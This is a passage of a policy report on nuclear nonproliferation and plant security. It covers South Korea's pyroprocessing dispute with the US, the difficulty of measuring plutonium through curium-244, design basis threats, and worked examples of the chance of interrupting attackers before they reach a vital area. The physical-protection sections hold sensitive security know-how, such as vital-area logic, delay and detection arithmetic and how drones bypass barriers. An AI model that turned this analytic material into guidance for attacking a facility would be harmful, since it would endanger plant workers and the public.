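The main argument for the Generation IV method is that it can be used early in design. *The GIF Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Methodology (2018)*, a paper reflecting on the method's use, explains that the first white papers could offer only a high-level evaluation because the designs had so little detail, but designers could still make changes to improve their systems. As the designs became more detailed, there was less room for changes, and the evaluations became more useful for showing safeguards researchers which new instruments they might need.

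An evaluation is least precise early in the design process, when it can most influence the design. Designers can still use a rough result to choose between two layouts, because they only need to know which is better. Better evidence of the method's value would be a record of a feature that a team changed because of an evaluation, with the ratings before and after the change.

Several teams have used the method on real designs. Van der Ende and colleagues list studies of Belgium's MYRRHA reactor, the European Sodium Fast Reactor, the Molten Salt Fast Reactor and a plant based on the layout of the Japanese Sodium Fast Reactor. They also see an opportunity to apply the method to Moltex Energy's proposal to recycle spent fuel in Canada for a molten salt reactor. Moltex has already made a preliminary assessment, based on the intrinsic features in the IAEA's 2002 report. The company aimed to argue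 that its plant can be safeguarded, whereas evaluators using the forum's method would have to look for the easiest way to get plutonium out of it.

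## South Korea's pyroprocessing programme and the claim of proliferation-resistant recycling

South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States gives the US government a say over what South Korea does with its spent fuel. The country accumulated more than 17,500 tonnes of spent fuel between 1978 and 2021, according to KED Global. KAERI, the institute behind the SMART100 reactor, wants to recycle it by pyroprocessing and burn the plutonium in sodium-cooled fast reactors. KAERI presents the process as proliferation-resistant, and the two governments have argued for about fifteen years over whether it is.

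### From oxide fuel to metal ingots

Conventional reprocessing, called PUREX, dissolves spent fuel in acid and yields separate streams of plutonium and uranium. Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and electric current instead. The fuel stays in shielded rooms, and operators handle it by remote control. They first chop it up and remove its cladding. Next, in oxide reduction, a current through molten salt removes the oxygen from the fuel and leaves metal. Much of the caesium and strontium, which produce most of the heat in spent fuel for the first several decades, dissolves in the salt.

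The metal then goes into a second salt bath for electrorefining. An electric current carries uranium to an electrode, where it collects as fairly pure metal, while plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium build up in the salt. Operators then recover the plutonium on a different kind of electrode, together with neptunium, americium, curium and some uranium. They can make this mixture into fuel for a fast reactor. Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann (2020), in *Nuclear fuel reprocessing*, describe the two products as a uranium ingot and a mixed ingot with equal parts of uranium and the heavier elements.

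No company has ever run the process commercially. KAERI has practised it on an engineering scale with depleted uranium in place of spent fuel.

### The claims about weapons and waste

According to Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper's *Dealing With South Korea's Spent Fuel Challenges Without Pyroprocessing*, South Korean officials have argued that they do not plan to separate pure plutonium and that pyroprocessing cannot yield a product suitable for weapons. Aju News says the technology is widely considered proliferation-resistant because its mixed product is far too hot and radioactive to use in a weapon.

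KAERI also argues that pyroprocessing would make waste disposal easier. South Korean supporters commonly claim that it would cut the volume of high-level waste to a twentieth and its heat to a hundredth, so a much smaller repository would be enough.

Both figures depend on what happens to the rest of the material. Uranium makes up more than 90% of spent fuel, so most of the reduction in volume comes from no longer counting it as high-level waste, though someone still has to reuse it or dispose of it. The heat falls that much only if the operator stores the caesium and strontium separately for about 300 years, or ten half-lives, and if fast reactors, which South Korea does not have, consume the plutonium and other heavy elements over many cycles.

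Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper also thought in 2013 that pyroprocessing would come too late, since many of the country's storage pools were due to fill up by the end of that decade and large-scale pyroprocessing was several decades away. They recommended dry storage casks, already in use at the Wolsong plant, and research into boreholes several kilometres deep. Intact spent fuel buried in boreholes would need no chemical separation and, in some scenarios, would take up one to two times the area of KAERI's reduced repository.

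Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has disputed the waste claim, citing American experience. Idaho National Laboratory has for years used pyroprocessing on metal fuel containing sodium from an old experimental reactor. After obtaining internal documents, Lyman argued in 2017 that the work had turned one difficult waste into several. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea's fuel is oxide, but both processes leave contaminated salt that needs its own treatment and disposal.

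### What the US laboratories found in 2009

The American recycling plan of 2006 relied on processes that never separate plutonium on its own, and the US government presented this as a non-proliferation benefit. Bari, Cheng and colleagues (2009) tested that claim in *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing*. The team, from six national laboratories and a consultancy, used the Generation IV Forum's method to compare PUREX with pyroprocessing and two families of acid-based processes, COEX and UREX+. They assumed that the host State had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and wanted one significant quantity of plutonium.

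The team sorted the processes into four groups by product, listed here from the lowest risk to the highest.

| Plutonium leaves the plant mixed with | Processes |
|---|---|
| uranium, neptunium, americium and curium | pyroprocessing, UREX+1b |
| neptunium, americium and curium | UREX+1, UREX+1a |
| uranium, in some cases with neptunium | COEX, UREX+2a, 3a and 4a |
| neptunium only | UREX+2, 3 and 4 |

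The last group was essentially no better than PUREX. Pyroprocessing was in the best group, but the team concluded that the differences among the first three groups were not very significant against a State, and that their advantage over PUREX was small. A State has the resources to purify the mixture or to change the process to produce pure plutonium. The team estimated that a State that had prepared before breaking out of its treaty obligations would need between a few days and a few weeks to convert the plant. The IAEA or the UN Security Council could need at least that long just to agree on a response.

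This conclusion applies to a State that can already design and operate a reprocessing plant of similar complexity. South Korea has never operated one. However, running a commercial pyroprocessing plant for several years would give a State much of the necessary experience, which would weaken the main barrier to proliferation.

Bari and colleagues found more benefit against thieves, who would need extra time, money and skill to extract the plutonium. They still placed every product in the highest category for physical protection. They did not expect the radiation to deter someone willing to accept injury, even if the product contained some radioactive rare earths. Jungmin Kang and Frank von Hippel had reached a similar conclusion in 2005, when they calculated that such mixtures would fall far short of the dose rate at which spent fuel is considered self-protecting.

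The mixture is also much more concentrated than the spent fuel it comes from. If half of the ingot is uranium and plutonium makes up about 85% of the other half, which is typical for light water reactor fuel, a significant quantity weighs:

8 kg ÷ (0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 19 kg

In spent fuel, the same plutonium is spread through 800 kg or more of heavy metal. Plutonium is therefore harder to steal after pyroprocessing than after PUREX, but considerably easier than if the spent fuel had stayed in its cask. Comparing pyroprocessing only with PUREX leaves out the option of not recycling.

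The ratings are based on expert judgement, like most results of the Generation IV method. Still, the Energy Department had been promoting these processes, so its laboratories had little reason to understate the benefits. The laboratories advised limiting reprocessing to a few States with strong non-proliferation records and choosing among technologies mainly by how well they help manage waste.

### Measuring plutonium by way of curium

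The operator of a PUREX plant can mix the dissolved spent fuel in the input tank, so a small sample represents the whole batch. A pyroprocessing plant has no such tank, and plutonium content varies along each fuel rod and between rods, so inspectors can learn little about the rest of the fuel from a few chopped pieces. Computer models based on the fuel's history usually predict its plutonium content to within several per cent, which is a large error when the plant handles tonnes of fuel.

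Counting neutrons does not measure the plutonium directly either, because curium-244 emits so many more of them. Safeguards specialists have therefore proposed measuring the curium and working out the plutonium from it:

plutonium = curium-244 × (plutonium ÷ curium-244)

The ratio in brackets comes from laboratory samples or a computer model. A tonne of typical spent fuel contains about 10 kg of plutonium but only tens of grams of curium-244. At a ratio of 300 to 1, a significant quantity of plutonium corresponds to about 27 g of curium.

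Curium builds up much faster than plutonium as burnup rises, so the ratio of curium to plutonium differs between the middle of a rod and its ends. Computer models also predict curium less accurately than plutonium, often with errors of around 10%. The decay of curium-244 is easier to deal with. Its half-life is about 18 years, so inspectors have to correct for a loss of nearly 4% a year.

Suppose the neutron measurement has a standard error of 2% and the ratio has one of 3%. These are invented figures, and the combined error is:

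√(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6%

Some of this error cancels if inspectors apply the same ratio to the material entering and leaving the plant, because they are in effect comparing the curium going in with the curium coming out. But the method works only while plutonium and curium stay together in known proportions, and they behave similarly but not identically in the salt. If some plutonium were diverted and the curium stayed in the process, the neutron count would hardly change. Inspectors would therefore need chemical samples from several points in the process to check the ratio.

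The electrorefiner's salt also makes accounting difficult. The operator reuses it, and it holds plutonium from earlier batches, so nobody can simply empty the vessel to close the material balance. More material stays behind in cladding, crucibles and electrode residues. If the salt held 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors could measure it to 2%, the opening and closing inventories alone would add an error of about 2.8 kg to the MUF.

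That would already be too much if the IAEA wanted the annual balance to reveal the loss of a significant quantity. By the standard applied to Rokkasho, the total error must not exceed:

8 kg ÷ 3.29 ≈ 2.4 kg

Whether inspectors can meet this limit depends largely on the plant's size. At 1% plutonium, a pilot plant processing 10 tonnes of fuel a year would handle 100 kg of plutonium, and the error could be no more than 2.4%. At a plant processing 100 tonnes a year, the error could be no more than 0.24%, about a quarter of the 1% that the IAEA expects at reprocessing plants. With the invented 3.6% error, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect at the larger plant would be about 118 kg, or 15 significant quantities. Even the larger plant would take 175 years to process the spent fuel South Korea had in 2021.

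A successful pilot plant would therefore be weak evidence that the IAEA could safeguard a commercial one. Bari and colleagues found that several of the alternative processes pose measurement problems that PUREX does not, and that some would need considerable work on new safeguards approaches.

Supporters have reasonable replies. Operators could grind the fuel to powder and blend it before oxide reduction to make samples more representative. Inspectors could record the electric charge that passes through the electrorefiner and compare it with the amount of metal collected at the electrode. The product comes in batches that operators can weigh and seal, and the process runs inside a thick-walled room with few exits, where neutron detectors would detect an unexpected transfer. Like solution monitoring at Rokkasho, these measures make a diversion harder to hide, but nobody has shown what probability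 of detection they would give at a commercial plant. Designers would also have to provide for them from the start.

### Whether pyroprocessing is reprocessing

Whether pyroprocessing counted as reprocessing mattered legally, because under the two countries' agreement from the early 1970s South Korea needed US consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel. In January 2010, after lobbying from Seoul, Washington agreed to a feasibility study of pyroprocessing before negotiations on a new agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korean Reprocessing*. A year later Richard Stratford, the State Department official responsible for such agreements, said publicly that pyroprocessing was reprocessing. This classification was sound, given how quickly a State could convert the plant.

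Von Hippel had argued in the Arms Control Association article that if the United States accepted South Korea's need to reprocess, it would struggle to refuse other countries, such as South Africa, which had already expressed an interest. He also pointed out that a South Korean plant would be inconsistent with the 1992 joint declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment and reprocessing plants. Many in Seoul no longer consider the declaration binding, because North Korea has long since broken it. But American officials feared that a plant in the South would make it harder to persuade the North to disarm.

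Washington's 2006 recycling plan weakened its own argument. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* criticised the plan for abandoning the policy of the Ford and Carter administrations, which had recognised the dangers of reprocessing and commercial plutonium.

Both sides can also cite South Korea's record. In 2004 the country told the IAEA that KAERI scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium in 2000 in small, undeclared experiments. Its Additional Protocol took effect the same year. According to VOA's *미국 "IAEA-한국 핵잠 검증 협의 환영"*, the US envoy to the IAEA said in November 2026 that the agency had concluded every year since 2007 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

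### The ten-year joint study

The two governments formally began their Joint Fuel Cycle Study in 2011. It was supposed to compare a wide range of options for spent fuel, but South Korea would support work only on pyroprocessing, according to Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper. By 2013 even that work had almost stopped because of the dispute over the new agreement. It later resumed, with tests on real spent fuel at Idaho National Laboratory.

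The steering committee approved the final report in 2021, Kim reported in *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. The study recommended further research towards commercial use, according to Aju News. South Korea's science ministry denied that the project had moved on to demonstration or commercialisation. Without disclosing the study's results, it appointed nine people to review whether the research should continue, according to Asia Economy's *10 Years of Research and Reexamination?*.

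American laboratories have published parts of the technical work, including diagrams of the process they tested in Idaho. This material helps engineers, but outsiders also need the study's measurement errors and safeguards assessment to check whether it answered the objections raised in 2009. In any case, a recommendation to continue research is much weaker than a finding that the IAEA could safeguard a full-scale plant.

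### The 2015 agreement and the 2025 fact sheet

The new cooperation agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs for twenty years. It allowed KAERI to carry out oxide reduction on American-supplied spent fuel at existing facilities, but not the electrorefining that follows. A joint commission would consider further steps in light of the study. South Korea still needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by the agreement, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* explains.

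President Lee Jae Myung and President Trump held a summit in October 2025. In the joint fact sheet that followed in November, the United States supported a process that could lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. Washington had accepted South Korea's goal without conceding that pyroprocessing was different from reprocessing. It was now willing to discuss reprocessing by name, so South Korea had less need to argue for the distinction.

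The fact sheet also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, which complicates the case for enrichment. South Korea's foreign ministry says the enrichment and reprocessing talks only cover civilian use and that submarines need a separate agreement, but The Straits Times described the push for wider rights as supporting the submarine plan. VOA reported that South Korea has told the IAEA it intends to make the submarine fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. A domestic enrichment plant could eventually replace those imports, unless the supplier or the new agreement ruled that out.

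### The talks of 2026

In February South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, agreed to seek concrete progress on nuclear cooperation, according to KBS World's *Südkorea und USA wollen nach Fortschritten bei Nuklearkooperation streben*. The first formal round of talks took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 June. The negotiators did not hold the second round planned for July and still had no date for it on 1 October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US coordinating foreign minister's visit for talks with Rubio* (2026) had earlier linked the delay to Washington's focus on the Middle East.

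Meanwhile, pyroprocessing had become part of the negotiations over South Korea's promise to invest $200 billion in American projects. *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나* (김, 2026) reported in September that disagreements over reactor designs and a pyroprocessing venture were holding up the first deal, and that the American side wanted to link the venture to the investment. According to The Korea Times' *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects* (2026), the projects announced two weeks later were a gas-fired power plant, eight large reactors and a review of a gas export scheme in Alaska, with no recycling plant among them.

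The location of any such venture would matter more for safeguards than its chemistry. If the plant were in the United States, its operator would not have to accept routine IAEA inspection, and South Korea would not control the product, although its engineers could still gain experience. If the plant were in South Korea, the IAEA would have to verify every kilogram of plutonium.

Korea JoongAng Daily reported that at the end of October a US official in Seoul saw opportunities for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing but said there were still "a lot of issues" to work through. Park (2026) reported in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* that the same official called Korean companies almost essential to America's nuclear expansion. That gives Seoul some leverage but does not solve the measurement problem.

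The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Newspim's *높아진 '핵잠수함, 농축·재처리 허들' 어떻게 넘어야 하나* (2026) reported expectations that this would make wider enrichment and reprocessing rights harder to obtain. Under US law, the president must submit a revised cooperation agreement to Congress. If it meets the standard legal conditions, opponents can stop it only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents could still hold hearings and press for limits on where and how much South Korea may reprocess, and under what safeguards.

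## How the design basis threat shapes a plant's layout

To protect a plant against thieves and saboteurs, a designer has to know roughly how many attackers to expect and what they might bring before deciding where to put walls, doors and guards. The State describes these attackers in its design basis threat.

### A specification that few designers can read

A design basis threat describes the attackers' numbers, training, weapons, explosives, tools and vehicles, their ability to attack computers, and the help they might get from an insider. A government department or regulator writes it using intelligence, as a standard for design and testing rather than a prediction. The operator must show that the plant's protection would defeat an attack of that strength.

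The IAEA added the design basis threat to its physical protection recommendations in 1999, in a revision that also added a chapter on sabotage, according to Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. The current version is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually called INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. It is only advice, but States see it as more authoritative than the IAEA's other security publications, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. States have included it in agreements with one another and sometimes in national regulations.

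Governments keep the details of the design basis threat secret because attackers could use them to work out how large a force they need to overwhelm the plant. Canada classifies its version as Secret. The United States publishes a general description but not the numbers.

Sharing the design basis threat with reactor vendors is difficult because they are often private companies working on a design before they have a buyer. Duguay (2020), who works at the Canadian regulator, explains the problem from its point of view in *Small Modular Reactors and Advanced Reactor Security*. A vendor holds no operating licence, so in some countries the rules that bind operators don't apply to it. Its engineers may be foreign nationals without security clearance, and it could publish the information or use it to win business in another country. The regulator still wants to share the relevant parts, including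 the loads from an aircraft impact, because engineers who do not know the threat may design against the wrong one. Vendors without access can study past attacks or hire consultants with police or military experience.

Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company designing a reactor of about 470 MWe, gives its engineers a "threat interpretation" based on the UK's design basis threat. According to the company's *Generic Security Report* (2025), specialists selected the parts of the design basis threat relevant to the reactor and added advice from other government agencies. This advice matters most for cyberattacks, where attackers' abilities change fastest. The company updates the interpretation as intelligence changes.

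The company also hopes to export the reactor to States with different threats and rules. A buyer's government would have to check the design against its own design basis threat. If it expected stronger attackers than the reactor was designed for, the operator would have to strengthen security at the site, probably with more guards and fences, because the building would be expensive to change.

### Finding the vital areas

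The IAEA's guide *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* recommends including security staff in the design team from the start. As Duguay summarises it, the team repeats the same cycle from conceptual to final design. Cipiti and Evans, in *3S-Informed Security for Next Generation Nuclear Facilities*, describe the cycle used at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Designers define the targets and the threat, design the protection, evaluate it, and repeat these steps until the protection performs well enough.

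What a thief could target depends on the fuel. Rolls-Royce SMR's fuel is enriched to less than 5%, so it falls in the third of the UK's four theft categories no matter how much accumulates on site. A fast reactor with plutonium in its fresh fuel would be in the highest category, and that fuel would need an inner area with its own barriers and access controls. Sabotage therefore influences the layout of an ordinary power reactor more than theft does.

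Saboteurs could damage the fuel directly or disable the equipment that keeps it cool. Rolls-Royce SMR's analysts go through the safety engineers' existing list of failures that could release radioactive material and ask which ones someone could cause on purpose. Unlike the safety engineers, they do not discount a failure for being rare, because an attacker can choose to cause it.

A vital area contains equipment or material whose sabotage could lead, directly or indirectly, to a serious radioactive release. Its boundaries depend on which combinations of equipment attackers would have to disable. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can keep the core safe, and one control cabinet that can stop both. Attackers succeed if they destroy both pumps or the cabinet, so the plant needs two vital areas, one for the cabinet and one for either pump. If the designer instead puts each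 pump in a separate room with its own controls, the plant needs only one vital area, because the pump in the protected room can cool the core on its own.

The designer then arranges zones around the vital areas. According to Duguay, a power plant usually has an outer zone with controlled access, then a protected area with barriers, intrusion sensors and searches at the entrances, and the vital areas inside that. Rolls-Royce SMR does not expect its dry fuel store or intermediate-level waste store to be vital areas, so it has put both outside the main security perimeter, which leaves a smaller area to defend.

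### Delay counts only after detection

Barriers are there to slow attackers until guards arrive, so the basic condition is:

delay remaining after detection > response time

A thick wall does little good if nobody notices the attackers until they have broken through it. The probability of interruption is the chance that a sensor or a person detects the attackers at a point where the remaining delay is longer than the response time, since any later detection comes too late. If detections at different points are independent, this is one minus the chance that all such points miss the attackers, as in the Generation IV method.

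In this invented example, guards need five minutes to reach a vital area. In the original layout, attackers take two minutes to get from the fence to the building, one to pass its outer door, two to get through the door of the vital area and one to do the damage. The designer then moves the building's entrance so that the only way in also passes through a heavy shielding door, which adds two minutes.

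| Detection point | Chance of detection | Delay left, original layout | Delay left, revised layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 80% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Outer door | 90% | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Door of the vital area | 90% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |

In the original layout, only detection at the fence leaves the guards enough time, so the probability of interruption is 80%. In the revised layout, detection at the outer door is also early enough:

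1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 98%

The operator could get the same result in the original building by stationing two guards close enough to arrive in under four minutes. But staffing each position day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. With leave and training, the two positions would take about ten employees for as long as the plant runs. The shielding door may cost almost nothing extra if the plant needs it anyway to protect workers from radiation.

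Attackers can choose their route, so analysts must repeat the calculation for every path to the target. If the revised building had a back entrance that bypassed the shielding door, the probability of interruption would fall back to 80%. Real delays and response times also vary, and computer models such as EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) allow for this. An insider might open a door or switch off a sensor, which would make the calculated probability too high.

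The guards also have to win once they arrive. If they defeat the attackers 90% of the time, the plant's overall chance of stopping an attack is about 88% with the revised layout and 72% with the original. Operators test this in force-on-force exercises, in which trained staff play the attackers.

### Features that do the work of guards

Every opening in a building needs a barrier, a sensor and someone who can respond, so a building with fewer openings is cheaper to protect. However, fire escape rules require a minimum number of exits.

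Many small reactor designs place the reactor below ground. This helps protect it from aircraft and weapons fired from a distance, leaves fewer ways in, and may reduce the release if sabotage succeeds. It gives less protection to surface equipment such as switchyards and cooling towers, an objection Duguay attributes to Edwin Lyman. Lyman also argued in 2013 that a well-planned attack could still cause a loss of coolant.

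**Separating** redundant systems forces attackers to break into two places instead of one, which takes longer and gives guards another chance to stop them. But spreading out targets that have no substitute makes less sense. The reactor and the spent fuel both need protection whatever happens elsewhere, and Sandia's designers found that keeping them close together helps limit the number of guards.

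Passive cooling, which relies on natural processes such as convection, gives a saboteur less to disable and can slow an accident. Cipiti and Evans expect that if a long-range attack stopped decay heat removal, serious problems would probably take hours or days to develop, and off-site responders could deal with them. But they add that "passive safety does not equate to passive security", because an attacker can cause events that the safety analysis did not consider. A passive system works only while its tanks, pipes and air channels are intact.

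### What Rolls-Royce SMR changed

The company says security specialists have contributed to its design since concept work began in 2016, and its public report gives several examples of how they shaped the layout. The plant will stand inside a berm, an earth bank that hides it from view and stops hostile vehicles. To keep people from crawling under the berm, engineers replaced large drainage pipes with several small ones that carry the same flow. They put the ponds for the cooling water tunnels outside the berm so that the tunnels do not provide a way in. They also chose layered steel and reinforced concrete for the spent fuel pool, and took advice on putting isolation valves where they would be easier to secure.

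These changes are inexpensive at the drawing stage, but most would be very difficult to make in a finished plant. A compact plant has less open ground to delay intruders than a large one, but it also has less ground for sensors to cover and fewer employees who might become insiders. The company lists the benefits of each main feature but blacks out the corresponding weaknesses, so outside readers can't compare the two.

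The company expects this approach to reduce the cost of security over the plant's life, but the report gives no figure. According to the report, the effect is "not straightforward to demonstrate in detail" and would be clearest in a comparison with the arrangements at older plants. The 2025 version covers one operating unit on its own site and leaves several matters for later, including security during construction and sites with more than one reactor.

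UK rules encourage this kind of design. In 2017 the Office for Nuclear Regulation replaced detailed instructions with security outcomes that each operator must achieve, and a company can use its own methods if it shows that they work. The outcomes are in classified annexes. When safety and security need different solutions, Rolls-Royce SMR normally prioritises safety and deals with the remaining security risk through measures such as access controls.

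### American rules for advanced reactors

US regulations have been more specific, requiring at least ten armed responders at a power reactor of any size. If each position takes five employees to fill, the plant needs about 50 people. That would be one person for every 20 MWe at a 1,000 MWe plant, but ten for every MWe at a 5 MWe microreactor.

In November 2018 the US regulator, the NRC, told its staff to begin writing alternative security rules for advanced reactors. Under the proposal, as summarised in conference slides by Cipiti and Evans (2022), an eligible plant would no longer need a minimum number of armed responders, could put its second alarm station off site, and could rely on local police to stop attackers. The three eligibility criteria covered the radiation dose outside the plant after the loss of safety systems and structures, whether attackers could disable the features that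 limit a release, and whether inherent safety features would keep doses outside the plant low even after successful sabotage.

In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors that takes the same approach further. Under the proposal, a company would not have to defend the reactor against sabotage by the design basis threat if it could show that off-site doses would stay below the limits even if such an attack removed cooling and breached the structures. Both sets of rules were still proposals at those dates, so a designer needs to check these conditions against the final text.

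### Whether small reactors need fewer guards

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the American industry, argued in 2016 that engineered features could reduce or eliminate the need for armed responders at advanced reactors. It reasoned that these reactors contain less radioactive material and release it more slowly, so the requirements should depend on the harm an attack could cause.

Duguay disagrees, arguing that plants will always need armed responders on site and that there should be at least as many of them as attackers in the design basis threat. In his view, designers should use hardened positions and better barriers to make guards more effective and more likely to survive, rather than to reduce their number. He also reports that some experts worry attackers could choose the less protected sites if regulators set requirements case by case.

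Lyman called cuts to the guard force "penny-wise but pound-foolish". Duguay reports his estimate that security staff account for 15% to 25% of a reactor's operating and maintenance costs, so a cut of one-third would save 5% to 8% of those costs. He also pointed out that a site with several small reactors gives attackers several targets.

Sandia's studies support parts of both arguments. Duguay describes one that compared low, medium and high security budgets for a hypothetical small reactor. It found that a plant with little physical security that relied on outside help could not protect itself against sabotage and needed armed responders on site. Cipiti and Evans report later models in which off-site responders took 30 or 60 minutes to arrive. These designs performed well, but they needed hardened walls and doors, mantraps (small spaces with a locked door at each end), fog and other ways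 to slow attackers.

In the worked example's revised layout, attackers detected at the fence still need eight minutes to finish. If outside responders need 30 minutes, the designer would have to add more than 22 minutes of delay, and if they need 60, more than 52. Cipiti and Evans doubt that outside responders could always meet such times, or that the extra barriers would always be worth their cost, especially for microreactors. They were also studying designs with only two to four responders on site, some with remotely operated weapons. Canadian rules require a human decision before any use of lethal force, and such weapons would need protection against hacking.

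The underlying dispute is over whether the number of guards should depend on the attackers or on the possible harm. A small reactor does not necessarily attract a smaller group of attackers, so on Duguay's reasoning its size does not justify fewer guards. But if successful sabotage would release very little, it is hard to justify the same force as at a large plant. The industry's case is therefore strongest for a reactor that stays within the dose limits after deliberate damage to its passive systems as well as its pumps. It is much weaker for a reactor that relies on thick doors and distant police to stop sabotage that would cause a serious release.

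### Drones, armies and finished concrete

A plant may run for sixty years, and the threat will change in that time. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, notes that the IAEA's 2011 recommendations added protection against airborne threats and attacks from a distance. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), those recommendations barely anticipated recent advances in drones, artificial intelligence and cyberattack. Attackers have since used drones in attempted attacks on nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East. The IAEA is now revising its recommendations for the first time in more than a decade.

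A drone can avoid most of the delay in the worked example by flying over the fence and both doors. Even if sensors detect it at the site boundary, guards may have only seconds to respond. A thick roof or an underground reactor helps more against a drone than another guard post.

A design basis threat normally describes criminals, terrorists and insiders, not a military attack. An operator's guards cannot be expected to fight off another State's army, so defending the site against one is a task for the State's own armed forces. In February 2025 a drone pierced the steel arch built over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl to contain radioactive dust and keep out the weather. Underground siting and passive cooling might limit the harm from such an attack.

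In its guidance, the UK's Nuclear Institute advises operators to reassess a plant when the State revises the design basis threat. If the operator finds a weakness in a finished plant, it can add guards, sensors and barriers but can rarely move a vital area. Duguay therefore recommends treating the design basis threat as a stand-in for threats nobody yet knows about. A designer might leave more distance between the perimeter and the reactor than today's weapons require, or the owner might buy extra land around the site.

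The American response to the attacks of September 2001 shows how much the timing of a change matters. The NRC left large commercial aircraft out of the design basis threat, but in 2009 it required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if one hit the plant. They must include features that keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and keep the spent fuel cooled or its pool intact, with less reliance on operators. The NRC had already certified Westinghouse's AP1000 design, so the company redesigned the building around the containment and had the amended design certified in 2011. The 2009 rule did not require owners of operating reactors to rebuild anything, but the NRC had them prepare portable equipment and procedures for cooling the fuel after a large fire or explosion.

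## Where safety, security and safeguards conflict and where they help each other

The IAEA's design requirements for power reactors, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, oblige designers to integrate safety, security and material accounting so "that they do not compromise one another". Accounting here means the State's own system for tracking nuclear material, which IAEA inspectors check. A designer could therefore meet the requirement without providing a place for the inspectors to install a camera.

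The IAEA's *Security during the Lifetime of a Nuclear Facility* recommends considering all the requirements equally from the start, but designers rarely do. *Time to Act*, the IAEA's account of a 2022 meeting, quotes Guido Renda of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre as saying that safety usually dominates, security follows and safeguards are "a distant third" at most.

The fullest official catalogue of conflicts is the IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), by a working group of the SMR Regulators' Forum, where national regulators have shared knowledge about small reactors since 2014. The group attributes many of the conflicts to the fact that security and safeguards, unlike safety, have to deal with people who can study the defences and adapt.

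### Getting out and getting in

A fire exit has to let staff out quickly, but security designers want doors to slow people down. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by the agency's nuclear safety advisers, warns that delay barriers can hinder escape and emergency response.

The usual solution is a door that opens freely from the inside, has no handle on the outside and sets off an alarm. US regulations require alarms on the emergency exits from a plant's protected area, and locks that still allow prompt escape. The outer face of the door must be as hard to break through as the route it bypasses. Otherwise attackers could use it to avoid the stronger barrier, as they could use the back entrance to avoid the shielding door in the previous section's example. An insider might also carry material out during a false alarm, so the exit should lead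 to an enclosed assembly area where guards can search people once the danger has passed.

Rapid access is harder to provide. VCDNP's *Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S) by Design for Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a 2025 seminar at which Sarah Case Lackner gave locked doors that block emergency access as an example of a conflict to settle early in design. Designers can move the controls that operators might need urgently out of the locked area, or install a second set elsewhere. They can also let the control room release the lock, but then an insider or a hacker might release it too.

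During an attack, guards may have to keep operators away from equipment that needs attention, or may be unable to fire without hitting it. Designers can choose guard positions that do not face safety equipment, but they cannot decide in advance whether a guard or an operator should have the final say at a particular door. The Regulators' Forum therefore recommends that operators coordinate their emergency and security plans and settle who makes such decisions.

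Even a cabinet of IAEA safeguards electronics could cause a safety failure if an earthquake toppled it onto a safety system. The designer has to anchor the cabinet or put it where it would not hit anything important if it fell.

### Fuel racks and drawings

Small reactors often use short fuel assemblies, and operators have a strong economic reason to stack them. If a pool holds 500 assemblies and each needs 30 cm by 30 cm of floor, a single layer takes up 45 m² and two layers take up half that. The smaller pool costs less and gives guards less area to defend, but inspectors above it cannot see the lower layer.

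The designer can accept the larger pool or stack the assemblies. If they are stacked, inspectors could verify the lower layer before the operator covers it, then seal the stack. If a seal failed, the operator would have to lift the upper layer for a new check, so the designer needs to provide enough crane capacity and spare rack space. Rack spacing is less of a problem, because the gaps that help prevent a chain reaction also help inspectors tell assemblies apart.

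Safeguards require the State to give the IAEA design information, but detailed plans of a plant would also help a saboteur. Designers can avoid much of this conflict between safeguards and security by preparing separate sets of drawings. Inspectors need to know about fuel routes, storage areas and every opening large enough for nuclear material, but not about the design basis threat, the guards' positions or the settings of the intrusion sensors.

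A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a State show especially sensitive design information to IAEA inspectors on premises in the State instead of sending it to the agency in Vienna. But the State cannot leave an opening off the plans for security reasons, because inspectors will compare the plans with the building.

### Safeguards data and computer security

Plants usually isolate their control systems from public networks, but the IAEA may want instruments to send readings to its headquarters in Vienna. Any connection out of the plant could give an attacker a way in.

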